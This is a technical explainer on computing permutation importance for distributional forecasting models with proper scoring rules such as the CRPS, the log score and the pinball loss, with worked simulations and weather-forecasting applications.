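# Permutation importance for distributional forecasts, measured with proper scoring rules

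## Distributional forecasts and how they are scored

Permutation importance measures how much a forecasting model depends on one of its input variables by shuffling that variable's values and recording how much worse the forecasts become. For a model that predicts one number per case, the average error is enough to measure this. Many models now predict a whole probability distribution, and comparing a distribution with the single value that later occurs requires a proper scoring rule. The idea began in meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 a way to score probability forecasts that forecasters could not exploit by reporting probabilities they didn't believe.

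A distributional forecast gives a full probability distribution for the outcome instead of a single number. It can be written as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less. A road crew deciding whether to spread salt needs the probability of frost, which a forecast of the average temperature doesn't give. The average can also mislead. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, plot a toy dataset whose outcomes fall into separate clusters, with the mean in the empty space between them.

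### Three ways to write a distribution down

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's maximum temperature as a normal distribution with mean 12 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. It can output this forecast as the parameters of a named distribution, here 12 and 2. It can output quantiles, the values below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability: 9.4 °C at the 10% level, 12 °C at 50% and 14.6 °C at 90%. Or it can output probabilities for bins: 16% below 10 °C, 34% for 10 to 12 °C, 34% for 12 to 14 °C and 16% above 14 °C.

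Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, built a neural network in all three versions and tested them at 175 German weather stations. The parametric version outputs the location and scale of a logistic distribution cut off at zero, since a gust cannot have negative speed. The quantile version outputs the coefficients of a polynomial that describes the whole quantile curve, and the bin version outputs 20 probabilities for bins with fixed edges. A named distribution needs few numbers but fixes the shape in advance. Quantiles and bins leave the shape freer but require other choices. For example, an even grid of bins 0.5 m/s wide led to physically inconsistent forecasts, so Schulz and Lerch had to derive the bin edges from the data. Since each form determines an F, at least approximately, the same scoring rules apply to all three.

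Most published work on the inputs of distributional models concerns models that correct weather forecasts. A weather service runs its simulation of the atmosphere several times, from slightly different starting conditions and often with slightly different physics. The resulting set of simulations is called an ensemble, and the disagreement among its members indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Raw ensembles are usually biased, and their members usually agree too closely. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reports that in a five-member ensemble for sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest in early 2000, the ensemble mean had a typical error of 3.30 millibars, while the typical spread among members was only 2.13 millibars. Post-processing corrects such problems with a statistical model that learns from past pairs of ensembles and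 observations, then turns each new ensemble into a corrected distribution. The model's inputs may include the ensemble's mean and standard deviation for the quantity being forecast, ensemble means of other weather variables, the date, and station details such as altitude.

Models in use in 2026 range from regressions with a few coefficients to large pretrained networks. Ensemble model output statistics, the simplest common method, makes the centre of the forecast a linear function of the ensemble mean and bases its width on the ensemble's standard deviation. A gradient-boosting extension can use many more inputs and selects the useful ones step by step. Quantile regression forests use many decision trees to find past cases similar to the present one, and forecast from the outcomes of those cases. Distributional regression networks, the parametric networks in the wind-gust study, learn nonlinear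 relationships between inputs and distribution parameters. In that study, one of the three network versions gave the best forecasts at 162 of the 175 stations. Conditional generative models, which produce random draws from the forecast distribution, are more recent. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) applies them to British wind speeds.

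Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data in general. The user supplies rows of a new dataset as context, and the network forecasts the outcome for further rows without any change to its weights. According to Landsgesell and colleagues, TabPFN outputs a distribution over bins and TabICLv2 outputs quantiles, while LimiX and Mitra first predicted single numbers and moved to distributions in later versions. The standard benchmarks for these models still score regression mainly by the error of the predicted mean, so most of the information in their forecasts is not evaluated.

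### Calibration and sharpness

A good distributional forecast is calibrated and sharp. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. For example, events with a forecast probability of 90% should happen about 90% of the time. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distributions, and it depends only on the forecasts.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) use a simulation to separate calibration from sharpness. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution that generates the outcome. This is the ideal forecast, the true conditional distribution of the outcome given the available inputs. Another knows only the long-run record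 and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which meteorologists call the climatological forecast. Both forecasts are calibrated, and their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, respectively. But the ideal forecast's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecast, entirely because the first forecaster knew one input, μ.

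The usual way to check calibration is to compute F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values up to y, for each outcome y. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. However, a flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are right. The simulation also includes a forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, whose every forecast is, at random, half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too wide. These errors nearly cancel, so the histogram is almost perfectly flat. Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration for rare events. Wessel and colleagues compared simple parametric models, distributional regression networks and generative models, and none of the three gave calibrated forecasts of extreme wind speeds.

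### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number S(F, y) to a forecast F once the outcome y is known. Most recent work treats the number as a penalty, so that lower is better, and so do Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward, and their formulas carry the opposite sign. Write S(F, G) for the average penalty of forecast F when the outcomes really follow the distribution G. The rule is proper if

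S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

so that no forecast beats the truth on average. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution attains the minimum.

Two outcomes are enough to show why this condition is needed. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and announces a probability p. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so the forecaster does best by announcing that rain is certain. If the penalty is instead the squared difference, or minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the forecaster does best by announcing 0.7.

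| Announced probability of rain | Average gap | Average squared gap | Average minus log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Improper rules mislead in the same way on real data. For the sea-level pressure ensemble, Gneiting and Raftery centred a normal distribution on the ensemble mean and set its standard deviation to r times the ensemble spread. The members agreed too closely, so r should exceed 1. Four proper scores were best at values of r between 1.62 and 2.41. Two improper scores with some intuitive appeal, the forecast density at the outcome and the forecast probability of a value within one millibar of it, were best at 0.05 and 0.02. A forecaster who relied on either improper score would have concluded that the pressure forecasts had almost no uncertainty.

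A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. The squared error of the forecast mean is an example. On average, it never gives a false forecast a better score than the true one, but it gives the same score to a very narrow and a very wide distribution with the same mean.

Four rules do most of the work in practice. The Brier score grades the forecast probability p of a yes-or-no event, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

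Brier(p, y) = (p − y)²

The log score uses the forecast density f, and only its height at the outcome:

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y)

For a forecast in bins, f(y) is the probability of the bin that contains y, divided by the width of that bin.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the entire cumulative distribution with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. In the formula, 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 when y is at most z and 0 otherwise:

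CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

This is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most z", added up over all thresholds z. The result is in the units of the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error. It also has a form without an integral over thresholds, where X and X′ are independent draws from F:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second lowers the score to account for the forecast's own spread. This version suits ensembles. With members at 10, 12 and 14 and an outcome of 13, the average distance to the outcome is 1.67 and half the average distance between members (counting each member's zero distance to itself) is 0.89, so the CRPS is 0.78. The log score is undefined for a bare set of points, which has no density.

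The pinball loss grades a forecast q of a single quantile, at level τ:

ρ(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At the 90% level, the pinball loss is 0.9 for an outcome one unit above the forecast quantile and 0.1 for an outcome one unit below it. The average loss is lowest when nine outcomes in ten fall below the forecast quantile. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1 and doubling the result gives the CRPS, so the CRPS of a model that outputs quantiles can be approximated directly from them. Schulz and Lerch train their quantile network on the average pinball loss over 99 evenly spaced levels.

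For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give the CRPS in closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

When σ is 1, an outcome exactly at the centre of the forecast costs 0.23 and an outcome two units away costs 1.45.

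### What a wrong distribution costs

Even the ideal forecast receives a positive CRPS, because the outcome remains uncertain. If the forecast is the true distribution, then y is itself a draw from F, E|X − y| equals E|X − X′|, and the expected CRPS is ½ E|X − X′|. For a normal distribution the difference X − X′ is normal with variance 2σ², which gives

expected CRPS of the ideal normal forecast = σ/√π ≈ 0.564σ

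No model with the same information can do better on average. The forecaster who knew μ in the simulation scored 0.56, which is this minimum for σ = 1. Hamill's forecaster scored 0.61 and the climatological forecaster 0.78. The log scores of the three were 1.41, 1.52 and 1.75, respectively.

The divergence of a score is the expected loss from issuing F when G is true, over and above the unavoidable part:

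d(F, G) = S(F, G) − S(G, G)

When lower scores are better, the divergence of a score is the expected score of the forecast F minus that of the true distribution G, with outcomes drawn from G. For a proper score, the divergence is never negative. For the Brier score, it is (p − q)², where p is the forecast probability and q is the true probability. For the CRPS, it is ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz, where F and G are cumulative distributions. For the log score, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ∫ g(z) log(g(z)/f(z)) dz, where g and f are the densities of G and F.

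The CRPS divergence is symmetric, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions that share a mean and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, forecasting either one when the other is true worsens the expected CRPS by 0.09. Forecasting the wide distribution when the narrow one is true worsens the expected log score by 0.32, and the reverse mistake worsens it by 0.81.

The same decomposition holds for a model with inputs. *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model's expected CRPS exceeds that of the ideal forecast by the integral of the squared difference between the two distribution functions, averaged over the inputs. A model's mean score is therefore the sum of a part that no model with those inputs could remove and a part that comes from its own errors.

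Waghmare and Ziegel describe another split of the expected score, into uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the expected score of the climatological forecast. Miscalibration is the amount added to the score when forecasts do not match the outcomes that follow them, and discrimination is the amount subtracted for telling cases apart. In the simulation the uncertainty is √2/√π, or about 0.80. This is also the climatological forecaster's expected score, since it has no miscalibration and no discrimination. The ideal forecaster also has no miscalibration, and its discrimination is about 0.23 because it knows μ.

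An analyst can measure how much a fitted model depends on an input such as μ by shuffling that input's values across cases while leaving the model unchanged. The resulting rise in the mean score is the input's permutation importance.

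## Computing the importance of an input, step by step

The calculation needs a scoring rule and a set of cases with known outcomes. With the CRPS as the scoring rule, it runs as follows:

1. Fit the model on the training data.
2. Forecast every case in a separate test set and average the CRPS. This average is the baseline.
3. Shuffle one input's values across the test cases. Leave the outcomes and the other inputs in place.
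4. Forecast every case again with the same fitted model.
5. Average the CRPS of the new forecasts against the unchanged outcomes.
6. Subtract the baseline.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

The analyst then restores the input and moves on to the next one. A shuffled input keeps the same average and spread, but each case now has a value from some other case. If the model does not use the input, its forecasts do not change and the difference in score is exactly zero.

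Schulz and Lerch write the calculation in one line. Let ξ be the i-th input, let xⱼ stand for all the inputs of test case j and yⱼ for its outcome, and let π be a random permutation of the numbers 1 to n, where n is the number of test cases. The altered case x̃ⱼ equals xⱼ except that its i-th entry comes from case π(j). Then

Δ(ξ; π) = mean CRPS(F(x̃ⱼ), yⱼ) − mean CRPS(F(xⱼ), yⱼ)

with both means taken over the n cases. The relative permutation importance divides this by the baseline:

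Δ₀(ξ; π) = Δ(ξ; π) / mean CRPS(F(xⱼ), yⱼ)

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, before it was used on distributions. He designed it for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. He compared each tree's error with and without the shuffled values, then averaged the differences over the trees. The comparison doesn't depend on trees, and *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) gives a formula for any model. Breiman's measure is the special case in which each tree is treated as a separate model with its own shuffle.

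Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, applied the method to distributional forecasts, using the CRPS as the score. Their networks correct two-day temperature forecasts at German weather stations and output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Rasp and Lerch shuffled each input across all stations and days of 2016, a total of 182,218 cases that were not used in training. The same subtraction works with other scores. For example, *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) uses a Brier score integrated over time.

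### A worked example

Take the simulation in which one forecaster knew μ, and call that input X. The outcome is then Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent standard normal variables. The model issues the ideal forecast N(X, 1), the normal distribution with mean X and variance 1, whose expected CRPS is 0.564. Four test cases are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Case | x | y | CRPS | Shuffled x | CRPS after shuffle |
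|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | −1.0 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.0 | 1.45 |
| Mean | | | 0.37 | | 1.24 |

The forecast for case 1 was centred half a unit from the outcome, and after the shuffle it is centred two units away. The mean CRPS rises from 0.37 to 1.24, so this shuffle gives an importance of 0.87. A different shuffle, which swaps the x values of cases 1 and 2 and those of cases 3 and 4, gives 0.64.

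The average CRPS over all 24 possible shuffles is 0.58. Across these shuffles, each outcome is paired with each value of x equally often, so the analyst can average the CRPS over the 16 possible pairs instead of making 24 rounds of forecasts. With n cases there are n² pairs, which soon becomes too many to score, but a few random shuffles approximate the same average.

In a very large test set the answer follows from the formula for the CRPS as an average distance minus half the forecast's own spread. After the shuffle, a random draw from the forecast is X′ + e, where X′ is another case's input and e is standard normal. The outcome is X + noise. The gap between the two is a sum of four independent standard normal terms, so its standard deviation is 2 and its average size is 2√(2/π), or 1.596. The half-spread term is still 0.564, because the shuffle moves the forecast without changing its width.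 Therefore

mean CRPS after the shuffle = 1.5958 − 0.5642 = 1.0316

importance = 1.0316 − 0.5642 = 0.4674

relative importance = 0.4674 / 0.5642 = 83%

The climatological forecast, which ignores X, scores 0.798. The shuffled model scores worse, at 1.032, because it still issues narrow forecasts, now centred on the wrong values. Knowing X improves the score by 0.234 over the climatological forecast, exactly half the permutation importance. Permutation importance therefore does not predict how much accuracy would suffer if the analyst dropped the input and retrained the model, which is what refit importance measures.

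### Difference, ratio or percentage

For one model on one test set, all three forms rank the inputs identically. The difference, 0.467 in the example, is in the units of the outcome, so it suits a reader who wants to know how much an input matters in degrees or metres per second. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines model reliance as the ratio of the error after shuffling to the original error, which would be 1.83 here, and also gives a version based on the difference.

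Relative importance helps when baselines differ. Schulz and Lerch fit a separate model for each lead time from 0 to 21 hours, and the mean CRPS changes with lead time, so they report Δ₀. However, Δ₀ also rises when the baseline improves, even if shuffling the input increases the score by the same amount as before. Relative importance also requires a score with a meaningful zero. The log score of a density can be negative, and it shifts by a constant when the units change from metres per second to kilometres per hour, so a percentage change in it is meaningless. The difference between two log scores does not depend on the units.

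Meteorologists often use a skill score, which *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) defines as one minus the ratio of a forecast's mean CRPS to that of a reference. If the reference is the model with the input shuffled, the skill score in the example is 45%, because the denominator is 1.032 instead of 0.564. The sign can also differ. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that reports the change in model quality, so an input the model depends on has a negative score.

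### What the number estimates

Take one test case and let G be the true distribution of its outcome given its inputs. An ideal model forecasts G. After the shuffle it forecasts another distribution, F, which would be right for a case that really had the borrowed value. The expected penalty rises from S(G, G) to S(F, G), and this rise is the divergence d(F, G). For an ideal model, then,

expected importance = average of d(F, G) over cases and shuffles

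With the CRPS, this average measures the squared gap between the forecasts made with the right value and with a borrowed one. Because the divergence of a proper score is never negative, an input's expected importance to an ideal model is never negative either. Under a strictly proper score, it is zero only if the borrowed values leave the forecasts unchanged.

A real model's original forecast, H, also differs from G. Its expected importance is the average of d(F, G) − d(H, G), the distance from the truth after the shuffle minus the distance before it. This is negative if the shuffle brings the forecasts closer to the truth on average. Suppose Y was 0.3X plus noise in the training years, so the model learned to forecast N(0.3X, 1), but the relationship reversed to −0.3X in the test year. The mean CRPS is 0.662 with the original values of X and 0.614 with shuffled ones, so the importance is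 −0.048.

Most negative values are probably due to chance. If an input is pure noise, unrelated to the outcome and to the other inputs, its expected importance on new data is zero, and the estimate will fall below zero about half the time. Yet according to the documentation of *TimeSeriesPredictor.feature_importance*, a function in the open-source forecasting library AutoGluon, an input with a negative score is likely harmful, and a model trained without it should do better. That conclusion is too strong for a small negative value. In a Pinterest ranking model, Arun and colleagues found 176 groups of inputs that improved ranking accuracy when shuffled. They then shuffled the groups cumulatively, in 20 random orders, and only 53 of the 176 improved accuracy in every order. An analyst who wants to drop an input has to train the model without it and compare the two models.

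### Held-out, training or out-of-bag data

Memorising the training data improves a model's score on those data. If a flexible model has used a noise input to fit the training outcomes more closely, shuffling that input in the training data will worsen the score, and the input will look useful. On held-out data, the same input has an expected importance of zero. Training-data importances can still help show what a model has overfitted. For forecasting, the natural choice of held-out data is a period after the training data, like the year 2016 in both German weather studies.

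Random forests offer a substitute for a test set. Each tree grows on a random part of the data, and the cases it did not see are called out-of-bag. Shi, Shepherd and Li (2026), in *Wilcoxon Random Forests for Robust Distributional Prediction*, grow each tree on about 63% of the cases and define an out-of-bag importance with the CRPS. Let O_b be the out-of-bag cases of tree b, and let CRPS_b be that tree's mean CRPS over them. Let CRPS*_b,j be the same mean after a shuffle of input j within O_b. Then

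importance of input j = 100% × Σ_b (CRPS*_b,j − CRPS_b) / Σ_b CRPS_b

where the sums run over all the trees in the forest.

Shi and colleagues applied the formula to 11,070 adults in Latin America who were starting treatment for HIV. Their forest forecasts the distribution of each patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune health, six months later. They averaged the results of ten shuffles per input. The CD4 count before treatment was by far the most important input, followed by the amount of virus in the blood and then age. A standard quantile regression forest gave the same ranking.

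The formula scores each tree separately, although the forest's forecast is the average of the trees' distributions. Averaging distribution functions never gives a worse mean CRPS than the average CRPS of the separate trees, and usually gives a better one. The denominator is therefore usually larger than the forest's own baseline, so an out-of-bag percentage is not comparable with a percentage from a held-out set. *Random Jump Forests* (2026), which defines both a held-out and an out-of-bag version, notes that a tree contributes zero to the out-of-bag importance of any input on which it never splits.

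### How many shuffles and how many cases

The computed importance of an input varies with the shuffle, the test sample and the training run. The importance from a single shuffle is already an unbiased estimate of the average over all possible shuffles of the same test set. Averaging over R shuffles divides the variance from shuffling by R but does not reduce the other two sources of variation. A larger test set reduces the variation from both shuffling and the choice of test cases.

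Both parts can be worked out for the example with Y = X + noise. With 1,000 independent test cases, the shuffle contributes a standard deviation of 0.019 and the choice of cases contributes 0.022. Combined, they give the first row below. The other two rows each cost 10,000 shuffled forecasts:

| Test cases | Shuffles | Standard deviation of the importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.023 |
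| 10,000 | 1 | 0.009 |

Arun and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, though they measured ranking accuracy instead of the CRPS, for 381 groups of inputs. Their reference was the ranking from one shuffle of 1.5 million cases. One shuffle of 150,000 cases matched it better than ten shuffles of 15,000 cases did, with a rank correlation 0.11 to 0.28 higher, depending on the output and the measure of accuracy. At 150,000 cases, a single shuffle also agreed closely with the average of nine others, with median rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. These results are about rankings, and individual importance values can be inaccurate even when the ranking is good. For smaller samples, they recommend three to five shuffles.

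More shuffles can't make up for having few cases. *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* (2019) simulated forests with ten inputs and either 50 or 1,000 cases. When the outcome depended on the inputs through a trigonometric function, permutation importance separated useful from useless inputs less well with 50 cases than with 1,000.

Permutation importance requires one pass through the test set for the baseline and one more for each shuffle of each input. Loading the model and the data can take most of the time. The Pinterest system keeps both the original and shuffled values in memory and evaluates all inputs in a single run. On 3 million cases, each additional input takes 41 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for a separate pass.

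### Intervals and tests

Because the mean CRPS is an average over cases, the importance is an average too. Let δⱼ be the CRPS of case j after the shuffle minus its CRPS before. If s is the standard deviation of the δⱼ, a 95% interval for the importance is

Δ ± 1.96 s/√n

*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) gives this interval and distinguishes its use for uncertainty about the population behind the data from its use for uncertainty about the shuffle when the data are fixed. For random forests, *A Central Limit Theorem for the permutation importance measure* (2024) gives a theoretical basis for the normal approximation.

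In the example with 1,000 cases, s is 0.83 and the interval is about 0.467 ± 0.052. This is slightly too narrow because each value of x is used for two cases, its own and the one that borrows it. The formula gives a standard error of 0.026, while the true standard deviation is 0.029. The underestimate grows if the analyst first averages each case's difference over many shuffles. The formula then gives 0.016 instead of 0.022, because it treats the pool of borrowed values as fixed. The analyst can avoid this problem by drawing whole test cases with replacement and repeating the entire calculation on each resampled set.

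Dependence between cases usually matters more. Two stations 20 km apart have similar weather on the same day, so the 182,218 cases in Rasp and Lerch provide far less information than 182,218 independent cases would. An interval that ignores this can be much too narrow. One remedy is to average the δⱼ over all stations for each day and treat the days, or blocks of several days, as the units.

A paired test uses the same differences. Schulz and Lerch compare forecasting methods with the Diebold-Mariano test, which also suits a comparison between a model's original and shuffled forecasts. For independent cases the statistic is

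t = √n · Δ / σ̂, where σ̂² is the mean of the δⱼ²

and it is approximately standard normal if the two sets of forecasts are equally good. In the example with 1,000 cases, t is about 15. Schulz and Lerch test each station and lead time separately and then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results, in their case to 5%. An analyst who tests dozens of inputs needs a correction of this kind. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, consider it sufficient for exploratory work and recommend a stricter control, on the chance of even one false positive, when the aim is to confirm a claim.

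A significant result means that the fitted model depends on the input, which can happen even when the input has no separate effect on the outcome. Burk and colleagues simulated an input that had no effect but was correlated at 0.8 with one that did, and the interval for the first input's importance lay entirely above zero. According to *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023), the importance of such an input does not shrink to zero, however large the test set.

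None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. A network retrained from different random starting weights, or on a different sample of years, may depend on different inputs. Rasp and Lerch train ten networks and average the parameters of their forecasts, so their importances are for the averaged forecast. That is enough to explain a model in use. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a way to study the learning procedure in general, by training the model on many resampled datasets and measuring importance on held-out data each time.

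Results from repeated splits are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio's standard correction replaces the factor 1/m in the variance of the average over m splits with 1/m + n_test/n_train. With 25 splits that each train on 90% of the data, the corrected interval is about 1.9 times as wide as the uncorrected one. Burk and colleagues include the correction in their R package and describe the interval's coverage as improved but still imperfect. Weather data need to be split by year or by long blocks, since a random split would put the same day in both the training and the test set.

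### One implementation and its defaults

The AutoGluon function works on a collection of time series, called items. It draws 50 items at random and holds out a forecast horizon's worth of time steps at the end of each. It shuffles each input's values across items and time steps, five times by default. If the user supplies no data, it uses the validation data from training.

For each input, the function returns the average importance, its standard deviation and a 99% confidence band. The importance is an absolute difference in score unless the user sets relative_scores to true. The score is the metric the user chose when setting up the forecasting model, unless the call names a different one. The model stays fixed, so the band leaves out the variation between training runs. The documentation recommends raising the number of items before the number of shuffles, in line with the Pinterest results.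 A sample of 50 items is small for ranking inputs of similar importance.

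## Choosing the scoring rule: inputs that move the centre and inputs that change the spread

An input can move the centre of a forecast distribution, change its width, or do both. Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalise errors in the centre and in the width, so the same model, test set and shuffles can produce different rankings of the inputs under different scores.

### One location input and one spread input

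Add a second input to the simulation from the previous section:

Y = X₁ + s(X₂) × ε

X₁ and ε are independent standard normal variables. X₂ sets the standard deviation s, which is 1 or 2 with equal chance, independently of X₁ and ε. The ideal forecast is a normal distribution with mean X₁ and standard deviation s, so X₁ affects only the centre and X₂ only the spread. Shuffling X₁ centres the forecast on another case's value but leaves the width right. Shuffling X₂ leaves the centre right but gives half the cases the wrong width, while the other half receive the same value they already had.

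With the squared error of the forecast mean as the score, the baseline is the average of s², which is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Shuffling X₁ adds the squared difference between two independent standard normal values, which averages 2, so the importance of X₁ is 2. Shuffling X₂ does not change the forecast mean, so its importance is exactly zero in a sample of any size.

For the CRPS, repeat the previous section's calculation for X₁ with a standard deviation of s instead of 1. The average distance term after the shuffle is 2√(1 + s²)/√π, while the half-spread term and the baseline are both s/√π. Subtracting both gives

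importance of X₁ when the standard deviation is s = 2(√(1 + s²) − s)/√π

This is 0.467 for the narrow cases, as in the previous section, and 0.266 for the wide ones, with an average of 0.367. For X₂, the loss from forecasting a standard deviation of 1 when the truth is 2, or the reverse, is

(√10 − 3)/√π = 0.092

and it falls on half the cases, so the importance of X₂ is 0.046.

For the log score, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the forecast has standard deviation σ_F, the truth has σ_G, and their means differ by δ, it equals

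log(σ_F/σ_G) + (σ_G² + δ²)/(2σ_F²) − ½

Shuffling X₁ worsens the expected score by δ²/(2s²), which averages 1/s². That is 1 for narrow cases and 0.25 for wide ones, or 0.625 overall. Shuffling X₂ worsens the expected score by 0.807 when the forecast is too narrow and by 0.318 when it is too wide. Each mistake affects a quarter of the cases, so the overall average is 0.281.

| Score | Importance of X₁ | Importance of X₂ | X₂ as a share of X₁ |
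|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean | 2.000 | 0 | 0% |
| CRPS | 0.367 | 0.046 | 12% |
| Log score | 0.625 | 0.281 | 45% |

The scores have different units, so only the last column is comparable between rows.

### Why errors of width cost less under the CRPS

If the centre of a normal forecast is wrong by a small fraction k of its standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS rises by about 0.28k²σ. If the width is wrong by the same fraction instead, the expected CRPS rises by about 0.14k²σ. Under the log score, the error in the centre adds 0.5k² and the error in the width adds about k². Relative to the centre, the width therefore counts four times as much under the log score as under the CRPS.

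The CRPS and the log score differ more when errors are large. For an outcome far from the forecast, the CRPS grows linearly with the distance, whereas the log score of a normal forecast grows with its square. For an outcome four units from the centre of a normal forecast, the CRPS is 3.44 if the forecast standard deviation is 1 and 2.91 if it is 2, so widening the forecast improves the score only slightly. The log score falls from 8.9 to 3.6.

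The CRPS still responds to width, so an input that changes the spread strongly enough will rank first under it. If the wide cases in the example have r times the standard deviation of the narrow ones, X₂ overtakes X₁ when r passes about 2.5 under the log score and about 4.5 under the CRPS.

The log score is not always the better choice, because its sensitivity lets a few cases dominate the result. If the model forecasts a standard deviation of 0.1 for a case whose true standard deviation is 1, the expected log score rises by 47 and the expected CRPS by only 0.18. If the forecast gives probabilities for bins, a single outcome in a bin with probability zero makes the importance infinite. Shuffling also produces many more such mismatches than the model makes on unshuffled data.

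### A case where dropping the spread input matters most

Bénard, Näf and Josse (2024), in *MMD-based Variable Importance for Distributional Random Forest*, open with a similar example. The outcome is normal. Its mean is 0.8 if X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and its standard deviation is 2 if X₂ is positive and 1 otherwise. A third input is correlated with X₁ but has no effect on the outcome, and seven further inputs are independent and irrelevant. Measures built for the mean cannot detect X₂ here. Their measure gives:

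| X₁ (shifts the mean) | X₂ (changes the variance) | X₃ (correlated with X₁) | X₄ to X₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.007 | below 0.006 |

These figures do not come from shuffling, or from comparing forecasts with outcomes. Bénard and colleagues fit a distributional random forest, which forecasts a whole distribution, and then fit it again without one input. They compare the two forecasts for each case with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions:

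importance of input j = average MMD² between the forecasts with and without j ÷ average MMD² between the full forecast and the overall distribution of Y

Two forests trained on identical inputs differ a little because training is random, so the method refits the forest once with all inputs and subtracts the importance calculated for this refit. A value of 0.76 means that removing X₂ changes the forecasts by about three quarters as much as removing all the inputs would.

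Choosing a kernel for the MMD is much like choosing a score. The kernel is a function that rates the similarity of two outcomes. If it is minus half the distance between them, the squared MMD is exactly the divergence of the CRPS. Bénard and colleagues' theory instead assumes a bounded kernel, under which very distant pairs count hardly more than moderately distant ones.

Permutation importance can rank these two inputs either way, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose the forecast is ideal and each input is positive half the time. Under the CRPS, X₁ has an importance of 0.066 and X₂ has 0.046, so the location input ranks first. Under the log score, their importances are 0.100 and 0.281, so the spread input ranks first, as it does in Bénard and colleagues' table.

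### One quantile at a time

The pinball loss gives a separate importance for each quantile level. In the example with Y = X₁ + s(X₂) × ε, the forecast quantile at level τ is X₁ + s(X₂) × z, where z is the standard normal quantile at τ. At the median, z is zero, so X₂ has no effect on the forecast quantile. Further from the median, z is larger in magnitude, so the forecast quantile depends more on X₂.

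| Quantile level | Importance of X₁ | Importance of X₂ | X₂ as a share of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.236 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.138 | 0.044 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.044 | 0.028 | 62% |

The importance of X₁ falls towards the tail partly because the pinball loss is smaller there. Raw importances can therefore be compared between inputs at the same level, but not between levels such as the 99% level and the median. Averaging the importances over all levels and doubling gives the CRPS results, 0.367 and 0.046.

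*Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the British electricity market. Companies that produce or use more or less electricity than they contracted settle the difference at the imbalance price. The models forecast the gap between this price and the previous day's auction price, at 19 quantile levels and with lead times of 15.5, 30 and 60 minutes. The shortest lead time leaves 30 seconds before trading closes.

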